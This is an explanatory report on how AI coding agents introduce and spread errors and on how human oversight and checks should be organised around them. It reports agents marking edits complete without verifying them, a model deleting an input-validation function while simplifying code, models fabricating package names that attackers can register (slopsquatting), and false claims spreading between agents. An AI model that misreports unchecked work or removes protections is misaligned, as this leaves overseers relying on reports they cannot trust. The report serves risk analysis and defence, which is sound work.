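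A test can only catch this mistake if its author knows what the program is supposed to do. An agent that writes tests from its own code may write one that passes only if the program changes the address of a parcel already on its way. That test would pass on the faulty code and fail once somebody corrected it.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens. They used 318 Java methods (short units of code) containing 233 real defects, each available in a faulty and a corrected version. Eleven AI models wrote tests from each version, and the researchers ran every test on both. When the models worked from faulty code, 3.84% of their tests confirmed the defect and 2.98% exposed it. When they worked from corrected code, the figures were 0.46% and 8.51%. Most of the other tests passed on both versions, so code can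 pass many tests and still contain the defect.

More capable models were not safer. The models that wrote the most tests that caught defects when working from correct code also tended to write the most tests that accepted defects as correct behavior when working from faulty code (the two rates had a correlation of 0.72). However, the models date from 2025. The defects also came from people, so the experiment did not measure what happens when a model tests code that reflects its own misreading.

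Hiding the code from the model when it writes tests is a partial remedy. Zhao and colleagues had each model describe what a method should do and then write tests from the description alone. On average, the models then exposed the defect in 73 of the 318 methods, up from 45. Adding the description but leaving the code in view raised the number only to 52. Most defects still went undetected, partly because the model had to infer the method's purpose from faulty code. At the shop, whoever asked for the feature should supply the description.

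A passing test can also make later checks less thorough. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some use test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

### From an invented name to a dependency

A program's dependencies are the packages it needs, which are ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If the shop's agent invents the name of a package for checking postcodes, installation normally fails and the error ends there. But anyone can publish on these registries, so an attacker who has already registered the invented name can get code onto the shop's machines. This technique is known as slopsquatting.

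Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and checked the packages they named against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions referred to packages that did not exist, about the same rate as for commercial models in 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common.

Only 25 of the 2,282 invented package names appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that registries had already removed as malicious. These rates apply to models without access to a registry, and an agent that looks up each name would catch most invented names.

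A user can also start the error by asking about a package that doesn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes one such request that misled 16 of 17 models. One of them supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. The model that fabricated least often in the study attributed another imaginary package to Microsoft, which gave the reader less reason to check.

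### From an old flaw to new code

Agents read existing code so that their additions fit in, and they may copy its flaws. If the shop's address page doesn't check that an order belongs to the customer changing it, an agent that later builds a page for gift messages may leave out the same check.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the surrounding code. In 96 tasks, agents built a new web application in a project that either was empty or held unrelated applications. Compared with the empty project, the share of new applications that worked and passed every security test was on average 3.4 percentage points lower next to insecure applications and 4.4 points higher next to secure ones.

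The effect was much larger when agents had to study the existing code to do the task. In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, agents filled in a missing piece of code while similar code elsewhere either contained or lacked a protective check. The share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. For the agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the share dropped from 91% to 42%.

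The effect is probably smaller for ordinary changes, because the researchers chose tasks with similar code elsewhere in the project and then edited that code to be more or less secure. The C and C++ tasks also had no neutral version, so the 35.4 points combine the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones.

Warning agents not to copy existing defects narrowed the gap but did not close it. However, when agents were asked to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so a separate request for review can find flaws that the same model introduced while writing. Because agents copy flaws, a team that repairs one also has to search for the same pattern elsewhere. Correcting the address page, for example, leaves the gift-message page vulnerable.

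### From one agent's report to another's premise

Agents that share a job often pass results to each other in ordinary language. One agent at the shop may report that the warehouse accepts address changes after dispatch, and another may plan the feature around that claim without checking it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists this as a failure mode in which an agent treats another agent's report of evidence as the evidence itself. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) gives a more dangerous example, in which a false claim that somebody patched a vulnerability leaves the unpatched system in use.

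Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in teams of agents and counted how many agents came to repeat it or rely on it. By the end, the claim had reached every agent when one central agent connected the others, and 98% of agents when there was no central agent. The lowest figure was 82%, in a layered team with some links across the layers.

They explain this with a model borrowed from the study of contagion. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability *δ*. An agent that doesn't hold it hears from *k* agents that do, and each convinces it with probability *β*. Its chance of adopting the claim is then

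1 − (1 − *β*)^*k*

In the team without a centre, the fitted *β* was 0.37, so an agent with three misinformed colleagues would have a 75% chance of adopting the claim in one round. The fitted *δ* was at most 0.025 in every layout, which means agents almost never abandoned the claim. These experiments used planted errors, so they don't measure how often agents produce errors themselves.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied errors that researchers had not planted, tracing 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems back to the first error that mattered. Half of these errors occurred within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study cannot show how often agents recover, because it left out successful runs. Other limitations are that an AI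 model did the tracing and that most of the tasks were general research questions rather than programming.

Coding agents often report work as finished without checking it. In 45 real working sessions, Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, found 322 items that agents had marked as complete after editing code. For 186 of them (57.8%), no check took place between the edit and the report. The work may still have been correct, but the next agent had only the report to rely on.

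### New flaws from repeated revision

Asking an AI to revise code can add flaws as well as remove them. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 24 short programs ten times under each of four kinds of instruction. They checked the resulting 288 sequences of revisions with Semgrep. Depending on the model, 4.2% to 10.5% of sequences ended with more high-severity findings than they started with.

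Other sequences improved. The average number of high-severity findings per program rose by 0.13 for one model and fell by 0.01 and 0.13 for the other two. On this measure, repeated revision did not make code less secure overall, although it damaged some programs. An older model, GPT-4o, did worse on a broader count that included minor findings. The count rose in 43.7% of its sequences, and still rose in 28.6% when the instructions asked for better security. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) also found that models added new flaws while fixing obvious ones.

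Chen and colleagues then rejected any revision that produced a new Semgrep finding. The number of findings no longer rose in any sequence. However, a separate AI reviewer found more hidden security problems at the end than at the start in 20.8% of sequences (about 20 of 96), against 12.5% (about 12 of 96) without the Semgrep check. The increase could be chance, but there is no sign that the check reduced hidden problems. In one case, a model asked to simplify the code deleted a function that validated user input. Semgrep did not report the deletion because it had no rule for detecting a removed protection.

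### The escape formula

A team can estimate how many errors reach customers from the number it makes and the share that each check misses:

Errors that escape = *N* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₖ

*N* is the number of errors, and each *m* is the share of errors reaching a check that the check misses. Suppose AI components make 80 faulty changes at the shop in a year. Tests catch 50% of them, code review catches 40% of the rest, and a staged release catches 50% of what remains. The number that escapes all three checks is 80 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12.

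If the agent writes the tests itself, so that they repeat its misreadings and catch only 20% of the faulty changes, about 19 escape. If the team also drops code review because the tests pass, 32 escape.

| Invented case | Left after tests | Left after review | Left after staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests catch 50% | 40 | 24 | 12 |
| AI-written tests catch 20% | 64 | 38 | 19 |
| AI-written tests, no review | 64 | 64 | 32 |

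The order of the checks affects how much harm the faults do, even though it doesn't change the final number. A staged release catches a fault only after some customers have encountered it, so in the first case 24 faults reach customers. The formula also counts all errors equally, so a team should do the calculation separately for the most severe ones.

### When checks miss the same errors

Teams usually know how well each check works on its own. They can multiply the checks' miss rates to estimate the share of errors that gets past all of them, but the result is correct only if the checks are independent, meaning that an error the tests miss is no harder for a reviewer to find than any other error.

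Suppose instead that half of the 80 faulty changes are slips, such as a crash when a field is empty, and half come from misread requirements. Tests catch 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misreadings. Review catches 70% of the slips and 10% of the misreadings, and the staged release catches 80% of the slips and 20% of the misreadings. Averaged over all 80 changes, tests still catch 50%, review 40% and the staged release 50%.

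| | Slips | Misreadings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Left after tests | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Left after review | 1.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Left after staged release | 0.2 | 25.9 | 26.2 |

About 26 faulty changes escape, more than twice the 12 that the simple calculation predicts. Review would catch 40% of all faulty changes if they all reached it, but it catches only 16% of those that get past the tests. The escape formula should use the 16% rate.

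Checks that miss different errors do better than the formula predicts. If review caught 32 of the 40 faults that the tests missed, only 8 would reach the staged release and 4 of those would get past it. A team with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of check than from improving one it already has.

A second AI model may not be a very independent check. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, which are fewer than 5% of the distinct invented names but account for about 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). Another model might accept such a name because it would have invented the same one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns more generally that agents built on the same model share blind spots and are less able to correct each other. A registry lookup doesn't depend on what any model has learned,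 so it catches these names until somebody registers them.

A team can measure how much its checks overlap by recording which checks each customer-reported fault passed. It can also plant known faults and see which checks find them. Planted faults tend to be simple slips, though, so a team that relies on them may overestimate how well its checks catch misread requirements.

### Errors over many steps

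The escape formula starts with the number of errors, which depends partly on how long the agent works. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the job, the chance of completing *n* steps correctly is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, an agent would complete 50 steps correctly about 61% of the time.

That is usually too pessimistic, because an agent can notice a failed test or an error message and repair its mistake. If it repairs a share *r* of its wrong steps before they do harm, the chance becomes

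[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and 80% of mistakes are repaired, the overall success rate is about 90%. But repair depends on the agent having evidence of a mistake and acting on it. A missing package produces an error message immediately, while a misread requirement may not produce one at all.

The simple calculation also assumes that mistakes occur independently. At 99% accuracy per step, a run of 50 steps contains half a mistake on average. If mistakes come in groups of five, because one early misreading causes the others, the same average means that only one run in ten contains any mistakes, but those runs are much harder to repair.

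### How safety standards classify tools

Engineers who build cars, industrial equipment and aircraft dealt with these questions long before language models existed. A faulty compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) can introduce an error into a correct design, and a faulty test tool can fail to detect one. Safety standards therefore require teams to classify their tools and, where necessary, qualify them, which means collecting evidence that a tool is reliable enough for a particular use.

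ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, combines two ratings to give a software tool a tool confidence level (TCL). Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team has high confidence that it would prevent or detect the tool's wrong output, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. A tool rated TI1 or TD1 is TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool is TCL2 if it is rated TD2 and TCL3 if it is rated TD3. The evidence required at TCL2 and TCL3 also depends on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle function would be.

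The detection rating corresponds to the later checks in the escape formula. Suppose a coding agent writes part of a car's braking software. If engineers test it thoroughly against requirements they wrote themselves, they may be able to justify TD1 and therefore TCL1. If the agent also writes the tests from its own reading of the requirements, that justification fails, and the agent could be rated TCL3.

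IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools by what their output can affect. A T1 tool, such as a plain text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the running program. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can miss an error in the program but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can create errors in the program. A coding agent that writes both the program and its tests does the work of T2 and T3 tools, and the team loses the protection of separate tools.

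DO-330 sets out how to qualify tools for aircraft software and is used with the standard DO-178C. It has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, and the level depends on what the tool does and how critical the software is.

| Use of the tool | Level for the most critical software | Level for the least critical software that needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
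| It automates one check and the team uses the result to reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| It could only fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DO-178C requires a team to qualify any tool it uses to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process without verifying the tool's output. An agent that drafts code may therefore need no qualification as long as engineers verify all of that code.

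### What is difficult about language models

These standards work best for tools with a specification. A compiler's specification defines what each instruction means, so engineers can test the compiler against it. A coding agent takes requests in ordinary language, and often nobody has written down what the correct output would be. It is hard even to call the misread address request a malfunction, because the agent wrote working code for one reasonable reading of the request.

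Testing a tool on a sample of tasks gives limited assurance. To show with 95% confidence that it errs less than once in 10,000 uses, a team needs about 30,000 error-free trials. The trials also have to resemble the real work. In experiments, Sun and colleagues found that a tool can write secure or insecure code for the same task depending on nearby files.

The evidence may also stop applying when the provider changes the model. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 through the company's general model name, but some of the accompanying data listed the model as V4 Flash, so he couldn't be certain which version he had used. A team that runs a model on its own servers can keep the version fixed, which makes earlier results easier to reproduce but doesn't supply a specification.

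For now, it is more practical to verify each output than to qualify the model. The team then needs checks that don't repeat the model's mistakes, such as tests that people derive from the requirement, and enough time to apply them to everything the agent writes.

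## Estimating how risk changes with the level of automation

A check only works if somebody has the time and authority to use it. A reviewer can reject a faulty update before the merge, but if the tool merges by itself, people have to find the fault afterwards. Feldt and colleagues based AI-SEAL's view of risk on this difference, arguing that the risk of using an AI component depends on how much control developers and users have over its decisions and how much time they have to exercise that control.

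On this view, risk rises with the level of automation because people have less time to reverse a decision. It also rises from process to product to runtime, because mistakes cost more to undo once the software is close to release or already in use. Feldt and colleagues illustrated this with two tools at level 4. One finds duplicated code for the people who maintain a program, so a mistake mostly adds to maintenance costs. The other helps designers build gestures into touch-screen applications, so its mistakes end up in the product.

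Feldt and colleagues judged risk from each tool's place on the taxonomy and collected no data on how often the tools erred or what the consequences were. One judgement also relies on the severity of mistakes, which the taxonomy leaves out. They rated an AI that helps to control drones as high-risk because its mistakes could have serious consequences, which would also be true at a lower level of automation.

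They conceded in a footnote that, for some tasks, AI may be less risky when no person has the final say. They thought an organisation should accept this only on other grounds, such as evidence that a type of system is safe, and left the matter to future work. In another footnote, they accepted that a highly automated tool can carry little risk if the rest of the system limits what its decisions can affect.

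Gren and Feldt later applied the argument at the Swedish manufacturer, where governance becomes stricter as the level of automation rises, particularly above level 5. Their paper is an experience report, and they did not measure whether errors did more harm at higher levels.

### A formula for expected loss

The argument is easier to test when its parts are separate. A simple estimate of the loss from a tool's errors is

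Expected loss = *N* × *w* × *u* × *c*

*N* is the number of decisions the tool makes in a period, and *w* is the share that are wrong. *u* is the share of wrong decisions that nobody stops or reverses in time, and *c* is the mean cost of one such decision. AI-SEAL's argument is mostly about *u*, although moving to runtime can also raise *c*.

Suppose the online shop uses a tool that updates the packages its programs depend on. In this invented example, 5% of updates are wrong, and each wrong update that people don't stop or reverse in time costs $1,000. At level 4, the tool recommends updates and a developer applies them. The developer has time for 100 a year and stops 90% of the wrong ones. At level 6, the tool applies an update unless somebody objects within a day. It handles 300 updates a year, but people stop only 60% of the wrong ones. At level 7, the tool applies 600 updates a year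 and reports each one afterwards, and people reverse 30% of the wrong ones in time.

| Set-up | Decisions | Wrong ones stopped or reversed | Expected loss | Loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 100 | 90% | $500 | $5 |
| Level 6 | 300 | 60% | $6,000 | $20 |
| Level 7 | 600 | 30% | $21,000 | $35 |
| Level 7 with an automatic check | 600 | 90% | $3,000 | $5 |
| Level 7 with a tenth of the cost per error | 600 | 30% | $2,100 | $3.50 |

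The expected loss at level 7 is 42 times the loss at level 4. The larger number of updates multiplies the loss by six, and the errors that people no longer stop multiply it by seven. The tool's error rate is 5% throughout, so a team that looks only at that rate would miss the increase.

The last two rows are exceptions to the rule that risk rises with the level. In one, the shop installs each update in a copy of its system and places trial orders before it goes live, so it stops 90% of wrong updates. The loss per decision is then the same as at level 4, although no person approves anything. The total is still six times as high because the tool makes six times as many decisions. In the other, the shop limits how many customers an update can affect at first, so each error costs $100. With both measures, the loss would be $300, less than at level 4.

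The example keeps *w* at 5% to isolate the other terms, but in practice *w* may change with the level. At level 4, developers might give the tool the easy updates first, so its average update would be harder once it handled all of them. The mean cost can also mislead, because one malicious package that gets into many programs at once may cause a year's expected loss in an afternoon.

### The cost of decisions that wait

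The formula includes the harm from wrong decisions but not the harm from decisions that nobody gets round to making. If 600 updates are available and a developer applies 100, the other 500 remain uninstalled, including some that fix known security holes.

Let *d* be the average cost of leaving one update waiting. The total loss is $500 + 500*d* at level 4, $6,000 + 300*d* at level 6 and $21,000 at level 7. Level 4 is cheapest if *d* is below $27.50, level 6 if it is between $27.50 and $50, and level 7 if it is above $50. With the automatic check, the loss at level 7 falls to $3,000, and level 7 is cheapest if *d* is above $5.

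So the safest level can depend on a number that few teams have estimated. The comparison also changes if the team hires more reviewers, because level 4 is slow only when reviewers are scarce. A low level of automation isn't automatically the cautious choice when it delays work that reduces risk.

### Whether people stop fewer errors at higher levels

The invented example assumes that people stop fewer errors as automation rises. Research on pilots, plant operators and others who supervise machines gives some reason to believe this, and having less time is not the only cause.

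In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. People are poorly suited to both tasks. Even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Skills also fade without practice, so operators may be least able to take over when something unusual happens and they are most needed. A person also cannot check each decision as it happens if the company automated it because the machine makes it faster or better.

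At the shop, a developer who has applied updates by hand for years knows which packages tend to break the payment page. After two years of reading the tool's reports instead, the developer may have lost that knowledge. People would then stop a smaller share of errors, even though the level of automation stayed the same.

In "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree. For example, a monitoring tool might collect error rates and trace the errors to a website's address page without help, but leave an engineer to choose the fix. The three researchers advised designers to consider first how each kind of automation affects people's workload, skills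 and awareness of the situation, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious a wrong outcome would be.

For air traffic control, they recommended a high level of decision automation only where the risk was low. Where the risk was higher, they recommended that the computer do no more than suggest an action (level 4). But they also saw a case for high automation when people have no time to respond, such as when a fighter aircraft is about to hit the ground. AI-SEAL treats lack of time for human control as a source of risk, but in an emergency, that lack of time can be the reason to let the machine act. A tool that blocks an attack on the shop's servers within a second may prevent more harm than one that waits for an engineer to respond.

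Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested the idea more broadly by combining the results of 18 experiments. A higher "degree of automation" meant that the machine did more of the work, or took over later stages such as choosing an action. At higher degrees, people performed better and had less to do while the automation worked, but when it failed, they performed worse and were less aware of what was going on. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

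That boundary is surprisingly low on the ten-level scale. A level 4 tool, which recommends one action, has already crossed it, although a person still decides and acts. In the updating example, the developer might stop fewer than 90% of wrong updates at level 4 if the tool recommends each update and is nearly always right. The step from approval to veto still matters, but people may already be using less of their own judgement before then.

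The experiments also suggest a trade-off. Suppose more automation saves an average of *g* on each decision when the tool works, and adds a loss of *h* when it fails because people recover less well. If the tool fails on a share *f* of decisions, more automation is worthwhile when

(1 − *f*) × *g* > *f* × *h*, or *f* < *g* / (*g* + *h*)

If a higher level of automation saves $2 per decision but each failure costs an extra $500, the tool has to fail on fewer than about 0.4% of decisions for the higher level to be worthwhile. A better model can therefore make a higher level safer even if people become worse at supervising it. The possibility of a rare but very expensive failure makes the higher level riskier.

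Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that this trade-off carries over from simple laboratory tasks to complex work. They varied the degree of automation for licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and reported in "The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings" (2020) that the expected pattern did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect. The disagreement is relevant to software development because engineers, like the plant operators, are trained, work in teams and have several sources of information. But one null result from a control room does not show that the trade-off is absent in software development.

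The effect probably occurs in software too, but its size there is unknown. None of these studies examined people who supervise coding agents, and most laboratory participants monitored a machine continuously, which is a different task from returning to an agent's finished work after an hour.

### When a person's final say makes decisions worse

AI-SEAL concedes that AI may sometimes be safer without a human final say, and there is more evidence for this than it gave. In "When combinations of humans and AI are useful", Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone.

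The effect of combining people and AI depended heavily on which did better alone. When people did better, adding the AI tended to improve the result. When the AI did better, adding a person tended to make the result worse, presumably because people overruled good answers as well as bad ones. Suppose the shop's updating tool is right about 95% of updates and a developer is right about 85%. Giving the developer the final say then helps only if they can tell which of the tool's recommendations are wrong.

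Human-AI combinations lost performance on tasks that involved making decisions and did better on tasks that involved creating something. Writing a feature with an agent looks more like creation, while approving a merge is a decision. A team could therefore gain from working with AI on the code and still lose from how it organises approval.

These results support removing people less strongly than they first appear to. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's coding agents, and few involved software. Many also measured accuracy, which counts all errors equally, as it does in sorting defect reports. A developer who wrongly rejects ten good updates but stops one data leak lowers the accuracy score, yet prevents the shop's largest loss. Whether a person should have the final say depends on which errors the person stops and how much harm those errors would have caused.

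As models improve, AI will outperform people on more tasks, and the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found would then be a reason to remove people's final say more often. But teams would need to know that the AI is better on their own work, including rare cases, and average performance on public tests doesn't establish that.

### What happened to projects that adopted AI tools

Researchers have begun to measure what happens when software projects adopt AI. Most of the studies below compare projects or people that adopted AI with similar ones that had not, measuring how much each group changed over the same months. This removes the effects of stable differences between the groups and of trends that affected both. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

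*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with 1,380 projects that had the same main programming language and similar activity in the preceding months. In the first month, adopters added several times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain in speed disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that searches code for likely problems rose by 30%, and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%. Both increases lasted longer than the gain in speed.

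Much of this increase seems to come from the larger amount of code. When He and colleagues held the size of the codebase constant in a separate analysis, they found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings and an increase in complexity of about 9%. In the loss formula, *N* rose clearly, while the evidence for a rise in *w* was much weaker. Even if the error rate is stable, the team still has more warnings to deal with. He and colleagues also estimated that extra warnings and complexity slowed later development.

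Cursor introduced its agent mode in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025. He and colleagues separately examined projects that adopted Cursor before and after these changes, and their main results stayed the same. This gives no sign that the more autonomous version did extra damage, but it is a weak test because early adopters could use agent mode later in the study period, and nobody recorded which mode or model each developer used.

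Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, came closer to comparing assistants with agents. They followed projects from the month of their first agent-written pull request. In 401 projects the agent was the first visible AI tool, while 117 had already used an AI-equipped editor. The change in those 117 projects shows what agents added to earlier AI assistance.

| Change after adopting agents | Agent was the first AI tool | Project already used an AI editor |
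|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

The complexity result in the last column is the best evidence here that agents make code worse, rather than just producing more of it. The projects with AI editors did not produce code noticeably faster after adopting agents, yet their code became more complex. But this group had only 73 comparison projects, and its complexity was already elevated two months before adoption, so some of the rise may have other causes.

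The line between assistants and agents is also unclear. Agarwal and colleagues counted Cursor among the editors that projects used before agents, while the earlier study counted it as an agent assistant, so an "AI editor" project may already have let an agent change many files at once. The comparison is between histories of tool use, which only roughly correspond to levels of automation.

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, returned to the same projects and checked whether each had stored shared instructions for its AI tools, such as coding rules. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. Warnings rose by 24% without the files and by 14% with them. If the files caused the difference, this simple measure would roughly halve the rise in complexity without lowering the level of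 automation.

That reading is open to doubt because teams that write such rules may also test and review more carefully or use better models, and some may have added the files only after adopting agents. The estimates are also imprecise. Their published standard errors give a 95% range of roughly 21% to 92% for projects without the files and 9% to 47% for projects with them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for further research.

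### Evidence on who still checks the work

Researchers can observe more of the checking inside companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, accounting for company-wide changes.

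The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. In effect, the company raised the level of automation for part of its merging decisions without necessarily giving the coding tools any new permissions.

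The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, although AI-SEAL would predict more harm. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It could mean that automated review made up for the missing human review, or that much of the human review had caught few problems.

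Reversals are a coarse measure. Counting them leaves out faults that nobody has noticed and faults that developers repair in some other way, and it doesn't account for severity. The total can also grow while the rate is stable or falling. The estimated number of reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. If each reversal did as much harm as before, the total harm would have grown even though the rate fell.

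Other companies show a smaller difference in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People other than the author reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. The people who use AI most may be people whose work gets less review anyway, in which case the tool did not cause the gap.

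Security findings become more frequent as the AI's share of the work grows. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. The researchers ran Semgrep on the project before and after each change and counted new security findings per 1,000 added lines. The rate was 0.12 when people wrote all the code, 0.15 when people and agents both contributed, and 0.47 when the agent wrote at least 99% of it.

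This apparent steep rise with automation comes from comparing sessions grouped by who wrote the code, not by who decided what to keep. Developers objected to the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts in every group. When agents wrote nearly everything, 65% of their code survived into the final change, compared with 56% in the shared sessions. Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect better code or less scrutiny.

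The rates may also exaggerate the difference between people and agents. The rate across all groups was 0.13, which is possible only if the mostly agent-written changes made up a few percent of all added lines, despite coming from 41% of sessions. Changes by people alone must therefore have been far larger on average. If some of them added whole libraries or data files, those lines would lower the rate for people but would be poor evidence of how securely people write code. The study also did not assign developers, projects or tasks to the three groups, so agents may have written more of the web applications where Semgrep finds many problems.

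Survey evidence is broader but weaker on causes. DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations deliver software, linked greater use of AI in 2024 with slightly slower delivery and less stable releases. Its 2025 report linked greater use with faster delivery, but still with less stable releases. This is consistent with AI increasing the number of changes faster than teams adapt their checks. However, the data are self-reported, and about 90% of respondents used AI in 2025, which leaves few non-users for comparison.

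### What a comparison of levels would need

None of these software studies separates the effect of the level of automation from the effects of the model, the task and the volume of work, though each rules out some alternative explanations.

| Study | What it compares | What it accounts for | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, on Cursor | Projects before and after adoption, against similar projects | Stable project differences, general trends, recent activity; codebase size in one analysis | Model, tasks and how heavily developers used the tool |
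| Agarwal and colleagues | Projects before and after adopting agents, split by earlier AI use | The same kinds of difference, plus earlier visible AI tools | Model, tasks, review habits and unclear tool categories |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | The same agent adopters, with and without shared AI instructions | Stable project differences and general trends | Model, engineering discipline and when teams added the files |
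| He and colleagues, on one company | Developers before and after adoption, against colleagues | Stable differences between developers and company-wide changes | Model releases, volume, tasks and changes in review |
| Baumann and colleagues | Changes by how much of the code the agent wrote | The number of added lines | Developer, project, task, model and scrutiny |

People also choose how much autonomy to give a tool, which makes simple comparisons between levels unreliable. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers rated the independence they gave agents on a five-point scale for 11 activities. They gave high independence most often for testing (53%) and least often for planning (34%), but the ratings differed much more between developers than between activities. A high level will look safer than it would be for a beginner if experienced developers grant more autonomy because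 they can tell when an agent is going wrong, and more dangerous if careless developers grant more.

A better test would give the same model the same kind of updates and randomly assign each update to level 4, 6 or 7. The researchers would record how many updates were wrong, how many of the wrong ones were stopped or reversed by people, and how much harm the rest caused. They could then vary the number of updates separately to find out how much of the effect comes from overloaded reviewers.

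Such an experiment is feasible for common errors. If people stop 90% of wrong updates at one level of automation and 60% at another, the experiment would need about 32 wrong updates at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of updates are wrong, that means about 640 updates per level. For a severe error that occurs once in 1,000 updates, the same comparison would take about 32,000 updates per level, far more than most teams handle in a year.

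## Deciding which decisions people keep, and which people

Few teams see enough severe errors to find the safest level of automation by experiment. Most teams have to set it beforehand by judging which decisions a person should keep and who knows enough to make them. Requiring a person's approval is not enough, because a developer who can tell that a refund page works may not know whether the refund rule is lawful.

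### Who can hold which decision

At the online shop, at least eight groups have a stake in what AI components do.

| Who | Decisions they can hold | What they may know that others don't |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner, who sets what the product should do | What to build | Why customers need a feature, and when address changes must stop |
| Developer | How to build it and what to give to an agent | How the code works and what depends on it |
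| Reviewer | What to merge | What the author may have overlooked |
| Tester | Whether the evidence is good enough for a release | Which cases have failed before |
| Security staff | What access an agent gets | How an attacker could use a mistake |
| Operations staff | When to release and when to restore an old version | How the live system behaves and who is awake to repair it |
| Management | How much risk to accept and how many reviewers to pay for | Budgets, contracts and legal duties |
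| Affected users | Usually none, though they can report harm or appeal | What a mistake did to them |

Some decisions need two of these people. A developer rating a defect's severity can work out what the fault does, but the product owner may know better who relies on the broken feature. A developer who wants a job done quickly gains from giving an agent wide permissions, while customers and operations staff bear most of the risk, so someone other than the developer should decide what the agent can access.

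### Deciding, vetoing, hearing afterwards and being accountable

On the ten-level scale, a person makes the decision at level 5 or below, can veto it at level 6, and is only told about it afterwards at level 7. The scale does not cover accountability, which means having to answer for the result whether or not one had any part in the decision.

A company can therefore make an engineer accountable for actions that the engineer had no real chance to stop. A veto works only if its holder has enough time, information and authority:

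Share of wrong actions stopped = *t* × *i* × *a*

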